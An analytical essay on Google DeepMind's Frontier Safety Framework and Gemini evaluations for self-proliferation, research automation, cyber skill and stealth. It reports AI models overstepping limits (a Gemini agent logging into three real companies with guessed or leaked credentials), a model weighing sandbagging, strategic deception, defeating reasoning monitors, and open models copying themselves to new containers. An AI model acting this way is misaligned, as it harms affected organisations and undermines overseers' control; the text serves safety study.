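Google planned to run early warning tests each time a model's effective compute, which combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power, grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Each set of tests would have a "pass" condition that a model should meet well before it reached the critical capability level (CCL). Version 1.0 of the framework has no such condition for autonomy, so outsiders could not tell whether Gemini 1.5 Pro's result of 25 out of 45 milestones was close to triggering a warning.

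### Why Google removed it

A footnote to version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains the change. Google considers misaligned models and misused models separately, and writes that most of the advanced risk behind the autonomy level is "now covered by our misalignment section". For misuse, its threat models suggest that a model at this level would need no heightened deployment mitigations, which are safeguards on how people use a model, and that security at roughly RAND Security Level 2 would be adequate. These security levels, from the research organisation RAND, rate how well a developer protects its model weights.

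Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2.0, does not mention the removal. Its "key updates" are recommended security levels for each CCL, a more consistent procedure for deployment mitigations, and an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control.

Google removed the autonomy level less than nine months after introducing it, at about the time it had planned to have the framework fully in place. Google had already applied the framework to Gemini 2.0, so it may have assessed that model against the autonomy level, but the announcement gives no result.

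The new deceptive alignment section has two thresholds, called instrumental reasoning levels. A model reaches the lower level if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the higher level if Google still cannot rule this out even with monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

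*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), read here in AGORA's unofficial copy, sets out two arguments a developer could use to show that a model is safe enough to deploy. The first is that the model is below the lower threshold and so could not substantially undermine control. Otherwise, the developer could argue that an automated monitor would catch the model's malicious behaviour, supported by tests of the monitor against simulated attempts to evade it. Neither argument requires knowing whether the model can earn money or set up a server.

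### What Google reported afterwards

The framework results for Gemini 2.5 Pro follow version 2.0 and cover its four domains. Google concludes that the model reached no CCL in any of them. The results table for Gemini 3 Pro follows version 3.0 and has a row for exploratory misalignment but none for self-proliferation.

The misalignment row does not fill this gap. Google focuses on three ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm: sabotaging code, research or decisions. It cites a 2025 paper by Phuong and others, who argue that such sabotage would require basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. Spreading to rented servers is not one of these threats, although it could follow if a model sabotaged the code that keeps it contained.

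Google published less about the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complains that Google ran its framework tests but released only a quick summary. The model met several alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had already met, and no new ones.

Comparable public scores for self-proliferation therefore stop at Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's footnote about removing the autonomy domain does not mention the ten challenges, so the company may still run them internally. Google did explain a similar decision in cybersecurity, where it retired several older tests because they added little to what its main benchmark already showed.

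### Whether the remaining levels would give a warning first

Google's reasoning is most convincing for a misaligned model that runs on Google's own systems. To spread, the model would first have to copy its weights out without triggering the company's security or monitoring. That takes stealth and situational awareness, so a test for those abilities could give a warning before the model had to earn money or rent a server. All four versions of the framework call for assessing "agency" and "tool use" across every domain, so it still covered how well models act on their own after the autonomy domain was dropped.

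The reasoning is much weaker if a person is helping. Suppose someone has obtained a model's weights and tells it to find paid work, rent servers and install copies of itself. The model doesn't need to hide from this person. Even if it were poor at evading monitoring, unable to carry out a major cyberattack and far from replacing a research team, it would still meet the 2024 definition of Autonomy level 1, but it might not reach any level in version 3.1. METR left escape out of its own threshold to allow for this situation.

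Google answers such cases with its claim about misuse, but it hasn't published the threat models behind that claim. The claim is plausible while a model runs only on Google's servers, where Google can switch off every copy. Google would lose that control if someone stole the weights, so the claim depends on security good enough to prevent theft.

Google's later changes make Security Level 2 look less adequate. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the recommendation for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs to a new "Security Level 2+", with additions meant to address insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. In 2024, Google was especially concerned about "well-equipped bad actors" supporting a self-sustaining model. If Level 2 needs strengthening against such groups for other dangerous models, it is hard to see why it would be enough for a model that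 can fund its own copies. The practical difference may be small, because Google says its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, and measures that protect a model for one reason also protect it for others.

The research levels are relevant to self-improvement, but a model could probably copy itself before reaching them. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches the automation level when it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Renting a server and installing a model on it is surely easier. Google also bases the alert threshold on research ability, so a model might be able to copy itself before it triggers an alert.

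Google also changed the test for its other research level, on speeding up AI progress. In version 2.0, a model qualified if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. From version 3.0, it qualifies only if it "has been used" to do so. Google may judge this using evidence of its own progress, which is a sensible way to measure acceleration inside the company but is little help in judging what a copy of the model could do elsewhere.

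Cybersecurity overlaps with self-proliferation when an agent steals money or computing power instead of earning it. The cyber autonomy level matched this risk most closely, because an agent that can break into poorly defended organisations on its own could fund its growth by stealing from them. Google removed this level too in version 3.0. The one remaining cyber level applies only if a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Many small thefts might pay for servers without coming close to that scale.

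### How much weight the misalignment levels carried

Moving most of the autonomy risk into the misalignment section mattered less because reaching a level there had few consequences. In version 2.0, the section was exploratory, but it paired the lower instrumental reasoning level with automated monitoring. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called the section "illustrative only", recommended no security level for models that reached its thresholds, and set no criteria for acceptable remaining risk. Google released Gemini 3 Pro under that version.

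Google did strengthen its treatment of misalignment elsewhere in version 3.0. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes future models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with this change. To address this risk, Google extended its safety reviews for advanced research models to large-scale use inside the company. Those reviews apply once a model reaches a research CCL, so a model that was good at resisting shutdown but weaker at research would not trigger them. Version 3.0 also briefly states that security measures protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", meaning copying out its own weights, but it attaches no test or level to that statement.

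Version 3.1 closed part of this gap. Google turned the lower instrumental reasoning level, with almost the same definition, into a Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold for significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. The claim that the misalignment section covers autonomy risk is therefore better supported for 2026 than it was for Gemini 3 Pro.

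This threshold is still difficult to check from outside. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the new thresholds but calls this one "notably vague". The author argues that it is probably the most important of them to get right, but that it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

### What the missing scores would have shown

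The break in the tests is regrettable mainly because agents kept improving after it. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the 2.5 models on machine learning engineering tasks and met an alert threshold in cybersecurity. Both kinds of work involve running commands, fixing errors and working through long tasks, skills that Gemini 1.0's agents lacked when their worms failed. Later models may have passed many more of the 45 milestones or finished whole challenges, but the public scores are not enough to tell.

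Passing the old challenges would not have shown that a model had reached Autonomy level 1, because they were much easier than real self-proliferation. If later models had completed all ten, Google would have needed harder tests to learn more. But easy tests are useful for early warning because they show progress before a model can self-proliferate. Early warning was the purpose Google gave its evaluations in version 1.0.

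Google also had a reason to give these tests lower priority, since Phuong considered self-proliferation one of the less likely threats. How much the missing scores matter depends on which abilities models gain first. If models become stealthy before they can support themselves, the current tests will give a useful warning. If they learn to earn money and manage servers first, a model could be able to spread with a cooperative user's help while scoring poorly on stealth and well below the research thresholds.

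## Tests of machine learning research from Gemini 2.5 onward

Google has published no direct self-proliferation scores since Gemini 1.5. The nearest substitute in its later reports is a test of machine learning research. Research ability is relevant to the self-improvement part of Google DeepMind's definition, because an agent that improves itself has to do some of what AI researchers do, such as training a model further, making training more efficient or writing better software around the model. It is much less relevant to acquiring resources or running copies, because the agent begins a research test with a machine, a starting program and a goal.

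Google's threat models for research ability in Gemini 3 Pro cover four risks. Dangerous AI could spread to malicious actors. Developers could come to rely on a capable but untrusted AI that subtly subverts their work. A large lead in automated research could destabilise international relations or concentrate economic power. AI progress could also become too fast for institutions to oversee. Google notes that most of these threats involve well-resourced actors. A self-proliferating agent running on a few rented servers would have far fewer resources, so thresholds designed for these threats may be too high to give warning of it.

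### How Google runs RE-Bench

RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, is an open-source set of seven tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each would take a human practitioner several hours. In "Optimize LLM Foundry", the agent must make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing the resulting model. In "Restricted Architecture MLM", it must build a language model without using basic operations such as division and exponentiation. This rules out the standard design, the Transformer, which relies heavily on both.

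Google runs only five of the seven tasks. The other two, "Finetune GPT-2 for QA" and "Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest", need internet access, which Google does not allow in this test for security reasons. Going by their names, the first involves fine-tuning a small language model and the second involves writing a scaffold, two of the most obvious ways for an agent to improve itself. Google may therefore be leaving out the two tasks most relevant to self-proliferation.

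Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in these steps:

1. It put the model in a scaffold from METR, with minimal changes.
2. It ran the agent 24 times on each task, with a limit of 2 hours per run.
3. It converted each result into a score relative to a human-written solution.
4. It drew a random sample of 16 runs from the 24 and kept the highest score. Sixteen runs of 2 hours use up the 32 hours that the test allows for each task.
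5. It repeated the draw many times, a method called bootstrapping, and used the spread of the highest scores to calculate a 95% confidence interval.
6. It compared the overall score across the tasks with the alert threshold.

The conversion in step 3 uses a formula that Google gives in its Gemini 2.5 report:

normalised score = (y − yₛ) / (yᵣ − yₛ)

Here y is the agent's result, yₛ is the result of a valid but poor example solution given to the agent, and yᵣ is the result of the task author's reference solution. An agent that does no better than the example scores 0, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that beats the reference scores more than 1. RE-Bench scores therefore show partial progress directly. In the 2024 self-proliferation tests, an agent either finished a task or did not, so Phuong and colleagues needed milestones and hints to see partial progress.

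Google divided the 32 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro in two ways. One was the 2-hour setting, and the other gave the agent 43 runs of 45 minutes, sampled from 64 actual runs. Both settings measure repeated short attempts, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent can sustain a single project for days.

### Why the best of many runs scores higher

If an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a strong solution in any one run, it has about an 81% chance of finding at least one in 16 runs and about a 99% chance in 43 runs.

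Graded scores rise in the same way. If an agent's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its best score in 16 runs will average about 1.13. The reported score would then exceed the human reference on average, even though a typical run falls well short of it.

Counting the best of 16 attempts is a reasonable way to measure what an agent can achieve when it can see its own score, because it could submit that attempt itself. In one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the score is hidden and the agent could not tell which attempt to keep, so Google uses the average of all runs instead.

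Real self-improvement is often closer to the hidden-score case, because an agent that had made 16 modified versions of itself would need a trustworthy test of general ability to know which one to keep. Best-of-16 scores may therefore overstate how well it would do. But an agent with its own servers could spend much more than 32 hours on a problem.

Keeping the highest score also makes cheating matter more, since a single run that exploits a flaw in the scoring program can set the score for the whole task. Google looked for cheating in its tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several hypotheses in parallel. Staff inspected a sample of transcripts, partly with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and looked especially closely at RE-Bench because other models had exploited its scoring. They found no evidence of invalid experiments, and several of the strong results came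 from creative solutions. Because they inspected only a sample, they could have missed a rare case.

### Results from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

| Model | RE-Bench result | Position relative to the alert threshold | Google's verdict on the research CCLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best runs at 50% to 125% of the best human-written solutions; average below the human baseline | Below | Automating research: not reached; speeding it up: "likely no" |
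| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Average of 0.96 | Below | Automating research: not reached; speeding it up: "likely no" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Average of 1.04 | "Substantially below" | Neither reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Deep Think mode) | Average of 1.27 | Below | Neither reached |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human-written solutions in two cases. Google highlights one attempt at the restricted-architecture task, in which the model found a way around the restriction by using aspects of MLP-Mixer, a previously published model design. Google comments that "creativity is substituted by knowledge." Drawing on published research in this way would be useful to an agent trying to improve itself, since a lot of that research describes ways to make models better or cheaper.

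Google found that Deep Think performed broadly like 2.5 Pro. It did better on some tasks, particularly the restricted-architecture one, and worse on others.

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three tasks. The Scaling Law result is stronger evidence of a reliable gain because Google averages all the runs on that task, so a few lucky attempts could not easily have doubled the score.

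The published averages suggest a smaller improvement. The rise from Deep Think's 0.96 to Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 is 0.4 points in total across five tasks. If two scores doubled and three stayed the same, the two must have started at about 0.2 each, which is low for a model family whose best runs had reached at least half the human level. Some of the other scores may have fallen slightly, or the test settings may have differed, since Deep Think had "at least 20 attempts" per task and Gemini 3 Pro had 24.

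Gemini 3.1 Pro then averaged 1.27 across the five tasks. On Optimize LLM Foundry, it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. Google describes this as double the human-normalised baseline, which fits a script that runs in half the time of the human solution. But putting the running times directly into the normalisation formula gives (300 − 47) / (300 − 94), or about 1.23. Google may transform the times before scoring them. Scoring this task as 2 instead of 1.23 raises the five-task average by about 0.15, and Google does not explain its choice in the model card.

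Google also tested 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation, so the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro reflects a change of mode as well as a newer model. Deep Think made little overall difference on RE-Bench for the 2.5 models, so most of the gain probably came from the newer model, but the model card doesn't include a score for 3.1 Pro without Deep Think.

### What the two research levels require

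Google assesses the results against two CCLs. Under the version of the framework that Google applied to Gemini 3 Pro, a model reaches Automation level 1 if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost. It reaches Acceleration level 1 if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result.

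Google expects the two abilities to appear together but set a separate level for each because either could raise some of the risks alone. It made an overall judgement about when stronger safeguards would become necessary. It did not calculate how much harm a model at each level might cause, since the threats are abstract and have no historical data.

Both definitions leave room for interpretation. "Any team" could mean every relevant team at Google or just one of them, and a model could probably replace one team well before it could replace all of them. The acceleration level was more specific for Gemini 2.5, when Google compared progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example of substantial acceleration. The newer wording omits both the dates and the number. If "historical rates" come to include years in which AI tools were already speeding up research, a model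 will need to do more to count as an acceleration.

### Whether the scores justify "not reached"

Google argues that an agent that does badly on RE-Bench is very unlikely to be able to replace a research team, because the benchmark is easier than real research. Its tasks need little background knowledge, are short enough for human experts to make significant progress in 8 hours, and cover a small part of what AI researchers do. A research team also has to choose which questions to pursue and work with large, unfamiliar codebases.

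This argument works well for low scores if the test brought out the model's full ability. Google made only minimal changes to METR's scaffold, and Gemini might have scored higher with a scaffold built for it. A better scaffold is unlikely to have let Gemini 2.5 Pro replace a research team, so the verdict on that model seems sound.

Scores on RE-Bench are no longer low. Gemini 3 Pro's average slightly exceeded the reference level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's exceeded it by 27%. Google had set the alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people on short, self-contained tasks first. That choice makes sense, since doing well on easy tasks does not show that a model can automate research. For the same reason, the benchmark becomes less useful as scores rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro has mastered much of what RE-Bench measures, and its score gives little information about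 the longer, messier work that would separate it from a research team.

Google describes its alert thresholds as internal. For this domain, the threshold is a specific average score across the tasks. If the scale and threshold have stayed the same, Google's published verdicts imply that the threshold is above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.27 and well above Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04. Outsiders cannot tell how close Gemini 3.1 Pro came to it, although Google's wording changed from "substantially below" for Gemini 3 Pro to "beneath" for 3.1 Pro.

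The distance from the threshold matters because Google also takes a score below it as a sign that no model will reach the CCL before the next regular test. This inference assumes fairly steady progress. The average rose by 0.08 from August to November 2025, then by 0.23 from November to February 2026. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, especially since the testing mode changed, but they are a reason to publish the threshold.

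The case on acceleration is weaker. RE-Bench measures an agent working alone, but a model could speed up research by helping people who do the parts it cannot do. In the same Gemini 2.5 report, Google says that poor results on its older hacking challenges can rule out full automation of attacks but not substantial help to human attackers, who could still work faster on the parts the challenges do not cover. The same reasoning should apply to researchers, yet Google relies on RE-Bench for both research levels and calls it a "suitable leading indicator" of acceleration.

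Google was more cautious about this at first. It had no dedicated test for the acceleration level when it assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its written verdict was "Likely no", although its summary table had "CCL not reached". For Gemini 3 Pro, the written verdict was "No", still based on the automation test score. A "no" is easier to defend under the new definition, which depends on what a model has already been used for. But evidence for that would have to come from the pace of Google's own research, which RE-Bench does not measure.

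None of these verdicts rules out self-improvement on a smaller scale. An agent could make itself cheaper to run, or fine-tune itself on new data, without being able to replace a research team. On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a fine-tuning script more than six times as fast, which would be valuable to an agent paying for its own computing time. But people had chosen the problem and supplied working code and a clear measure of success, so the result does not show that the model could decide what to improve about itself or check that a change had worked. Still, this result is more informative about the self-improvement part of self-proliferation than the statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached neither CCL.

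### Gemini 4 Argon and evidence from inside Google

For Gemini 4 Argon, Google added an assessment of how far AI has automated research within Google DeepMind. Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some components of the research are "getting automated, but humans remain involved". Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, Google DeepMind published cards for four Flash models, Gemini 3.5 to 3.8.

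Google also says it cannot rule out that Argon is approaching some capability levels. According to a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, these cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, and stealth and situational awareness, but not machine learning research.

Large gains on individual tasks, like the one on the fine-tuning script, can coexist with a modest change in the pace of research because the remaining human work limits the overall speed. If AI instantly did the work that takes up 30% of a project's time, and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the speed, the example in Google's older definition, would require AI to instantly do the work that takes up half of the time.

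This kind of evidence fits the acceleration level much better than RE-Bench does, because the level depends on whether a model has actually sped up AI development. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because only Google can see how its researchers work. Mowshowitz says the industry is moving towards such holistic assessments, and argues that they work only if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules. He considers the major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

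The need for human help matters more for self-proliferation than for Google's own research. At Google, a researcher can step in when the model gets stuck, and the work still speeds up a little. An agent on a rented server would have to get past those problems itself or go without the improvement. Google's finding is therefore some evidence that Argon could not improve itself at the level of a research laboratory without help, but it leaves open whether Argon could make simpler improvements alone.

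## Cyber, situational awareness and external tests from Gemini 2.5 onward

An agent that spreads has to get onto computers and stay there, and skill at machine learning research doesn't help with either. Google's tests of hacking and stealth are more relevant, because an agent could break into machines to get money or computing power and hide from defenders or overseers to keep them. But Google designed these tests around other threats, and none that it describes requires an agent to copy itself.

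| Model | Cyber | Stealth | Situational awareness | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 hard challenges | About the same as Gemini 3 Pro | About the same as Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber alert threshold met; no CCL reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 complete attacks | 1 of 4 challenges | 3 of 11 challenges | Cyber alert threshold met; no CCL reached |
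| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro; no counts given | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, but uneven | Cyber alert threshold met; no CCL reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Significant step up | Significant step up | Significant step up | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching the cyber CCL and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |

### Hacking skills and whole attacks

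Google measures hacking skill with 50 challenges that it developed with a third party, 12 of which it rates as hard. Each challenge isolates one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known software flaw. The challenges cover four skills: researching a target, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden during and after an operation. The first three help an agent get in, but staying hidden matters most to one that has to keep its copies running. Google reports results by difficulty, not by skill, so a model could score well overall and be weak at staying hidden without the results showing it.

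The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. Without those two, the count would be 9.

A challenge counts as solved if a single attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. An agent with a 1% success rate would succeed at least once in 75 attempts about 53% of the time. The score of 11 out of 12 therefore measures what the model can do occasionally, which suits Google's concern with human attackers, who can keep trying. It is less informative about an agent that has to support itself, because failed break-ins use up computing time and attract attention.

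Google tested the two generations under slightly different conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts, more than its successor, so the number of attempts cannot explain its lower score. But Gemini 3 Pro had more steps per attempt than the 40 that Google allowed other models, and it had extra tools, including web search. Google acknowledges that this rules out a strict comparison and says that it would rather measure the newest models accurately. That is a sensible priority for a safety test, but some of the rise from 6 to 11 may come from the extra steps and tools.

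Google expected these challenges to become too easy for the models, so it built 13 harder ones that each simulate a complete attack. An agent might have to research the target, exploit a flaw, map the target's network and then exploit another flaw. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13.

This is probably partly because pass rates multiply, as they do for milestones. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages in a quarter of its attempts. If the stages were separate challenges with 75 attempts each, it would almost certainly solve all four. If it had to pass all four in a single run, its chance of success would be 1 in 256 per run, and 75 attempts would produce a complete run only about a quarter of the time.

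A chain also requires an agent to carry its findings from one stage to the next and decide what to do with them, which a challenge that isolates one skill does not. The individual stages may be harder in the new set too, so chaining may not explain the whole gap.

The 2024 self-proliferation tests produced a similar split. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 25 of 45 milestones but completed none of the ten tasks. The comparison is loose because those milestones were steps in the tasks, whereas the 12 hard hacking challenges are not steps in the 13 attacks. Google published no partial scores for the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how far Gemini 3 Pro got in them. The sample is also small enough that a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each attack would still fail all 13 about one time in 18.

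Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but gives no challenge counts. Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its cost, and showed no greater ability even with a lot of computing. Cost per success matters for an agent that pays for its own computing, so the ordinary mode is more relevant to self-proliferation.

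In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Google was less reassuring about Gemini 4 Argon and warned that it may be approaching the cyber CCL. That CCL concerns how much a model helps human attackers, so the warning doesn't establish whether Argon could carry out an attack alone.

Argon's first users are trusted cyber defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* attributes this restriction to the model's advanced hacking ability. It also reports that Argon scored 51.3% on AutomationBench, which measures end-to-end execution of core business functions. The score is somewhat relevant to whether Argon could earn money, since a self-supporting agent could sell such work. But a business benchmark does not require the agent to find a customer, collect payment or rent a server with the proceeds.

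### Situational awareness and stealth

Situational awareness and stealth matter for self-proliferation when an agent tries to leave a supervised environment or has to keep copies running unnoticed. In the stealth challenges, the model has a hidden objective and must reach it without raising suspicion. The situational awareness challenges test whether it can reason about itself as an agent in a particular setting and act on its conclusions.

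Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google gave an earlier, similar version of the model 50 attempts. Most scores were close to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, and many were lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Two situational awareness scores rose notably, and one stealth score fell sharply. Google concluded that the model lacked the skills for the lower instrumental reasoning level, which also rules out the higher one. That conclusion has a wide margin because Google's threshold for dangerous stealth is roughly the 95th percentile of human ability.

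Google's report is inconsistent about the number of stealth tests, giving five in the discussion of threats but four in the method and results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety testing, lists five by name. Google's text on Gemini 3 Pro discusses four of these and leaves out "decision sabotage", so that is probably the missing test. A result of one in five would be no more alarming than one in four, but the omission is odd because decision sabotage is also one of the three ways Google expects a misaligned model to cause severe harm.

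Low scores are reassuring only if the model tried to do well. Google searched its transcripts for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to avoid looking dangerous, and found no examples. It did find transcripts in which the model's written reasoning showed that it recognised its environment as artificial. In its written reasoning during one stealth test, the model considered sandbagging to avoid being stopped, but chose to pursue the hidden goal instead.

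Gemini 3.1 Pro's stealth was about the same, but its situational awareness had improved. It almost always solved three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind found its performance on the other challenges inconsistent and placed it below the alert threshold.

By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Argon was approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. When it removed the autonomy level in 2025, Google had argued that the misalignment section covered most of the same risk. Argon's result is a notable change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had not triggered a warning in that section. However, the warning concerns evading oversight, and an agent that could do so would still need to find computers to run on.

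Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models, though it is unclear how far this affects its results. He also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. That loss of performance could protect Google while the model runs on its servers, because planning an escape is presumably a hard task. An agent already running on someone else's server would have no such monitor to avoid.

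Google responded with a platform for monitoring agents and a broader assessment of the risk of losing control of its models. It also began assessing what its models tend to do, which the Future of Life Institute had found missing from Google's earlier tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes checks for cheating and for overreach, where a model continues with a task it should not or cannot do.

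### What the external testers found

Independent groups also tested an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods. They found it faster than people at some cybersecurity tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). It was stronger on easy tasks than on hard ones.

External testers also examined whether the model could sabotage AI research it was working on. It was better at this than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. The testers judged it unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way on its own when used inside Google. Google's experts agreed, noting that it could not reliably complete such sabotage without intervention. The 13 simulated attacks exposed the same weakness.

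The most worrying finding was "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. This argument depends on the model's low scores in those areas, and would be harder to make for Argon if Argon had the same tendency. That is one reason to test tendencies separately from capabilities.

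Google did not name the testers, and its phrase "third party evaluator(s)" leaves unclear how many there were. A reader commenting on thezvi, Mowshowitz's newsletter, saw no reason for this and argued that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account when a model comes out, even if their full reports took longer. The complaint is reasonable, because Google describes the external results as consistent with its own in several areas, and outsiders cannot ask unnamed testers whether they agree.

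In its summaries of this work, Google mentions no tests of replication or resource acquisition. It also published no external findings on replication for Gemini 1.0.

### The Irregular test in May 2026

During a cybersecurity test in May 2026, a Gemini agent entered the systems of three real companies. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI systems, was running the model in an environment of fictional companies that should have had no internet access. Someone had enabled the connection by mistake, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian summary of press reports.

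In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two, it searched the web, found other companies' credentials in public online repositories, and used them to log in. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, gave this account in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* and added, "In all three of these instances, the model stopped."

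Google says the model mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model retrieved no information. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Anthropic's Claude, which did not stop after recognising that it had reached real companies.

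The incident is good evidence of a limited kind of autonomy. The model searched the web, recognised that what it found would open a system, and used it, apparently without step-by-step help. Pan and colleagues list getting past a login as one of the steps in replication.

The break-ins are also consistent with Gemini 3 Pro completing none of the 13 simulated attacks. Guessable passwords and exposed credentials are far easier to exploit than a target that requires a multi-stage attack. The guesswork that weakened Gemini 1.0's worms can be enough on the real internet, where some machines are poorly secured. An agent looking for any available machine can choose the weakest, so tests built around high-impact attacks may underestimate how easily it could find a machine to use.

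None of the accounts describes the model copying its weights, installing a model or scaffold on the companies' machines, obtaining money or arranging to return later. To replicate fully, it would first have needed its own weights. The accounts also call the model only "Gemini", so the result cannot be assigned to any one generation in the table.

The stops are encouraging, but they are evidence about the model's behaviour, not the limits of its capabilities. Three cases are very few, since a model that continued in half of such situations would still stop in all three one time in eight. To stop, the model also had to recognise that it had left the test, which is a form of situational awareness. A stop of this kind offers little protection if a user tells the model that the target is real and asks it to continue.

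According to ETV Bharat, Google said it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. The model's own restraint may have worked, but Google's explanation is hard to accept in full because the company did not know about the May break-ins for about two months. Irregular told Google about them only in late July, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google learned of them from that notice.

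## Independent experiments on self-replication

Google has published no third-party findings on whether a Gemini model can copy itself. The direct evidence comes from independent researchers, who mostly tested other developers' models. Some of their agents copied themselves in most attempts, while others could not keep a copy running. Much of the difference comes from how much of the task the researchers did for the agent.

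### The Fudan experiment

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves from start to finish without human help. Each system combined the same scaffold with a model that anyone can download. The models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and other developers, and ranged from about 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters.

Each agent ran in a container and could read a folder containing its own weights and code. The researchers told it to replicate itself in a second container and gave it the address of a login service and a working passkey, but did not tell it what steps to take. The four milestones were obtaining the second container, transferring the files, starting the model and starting the agent program. They group the eight steps that Pan and colleagues used to compare developers' tests.

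The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the software list, so the agent had to identify and install them. Larger models had two hours per attempt and smaller ones had 40 minutes. An attempt succeeded if the model and the agent program were both running in the new container and the copy replied to a greeting.

Each system made ten attempts. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven. With so few attempts, a true success rate between about 35% and 93% would fit that result. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, copied itself in three of its ten attempts. Pan and colleagues refer to nine successful systems in some places and 11 in others, so the exact count is uncertain, but either number supports their main finding that ordinary open models could do the task.

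Success rose with general ability, correlating at about 0.69 with a model's average score on LiveBench, a public benchmark. No model scoring below 39 succeeded. Better models also recovered from errors better. In one run, a Mistral agent that did not know how to start its own model guessed which file to use, read that file to find out why the guess was wrong, then searched its folders until it found the right one. Gemini 1.0's agents had lacked this persistence when they repeated the same call or guessed at a target's weakness without investigating.

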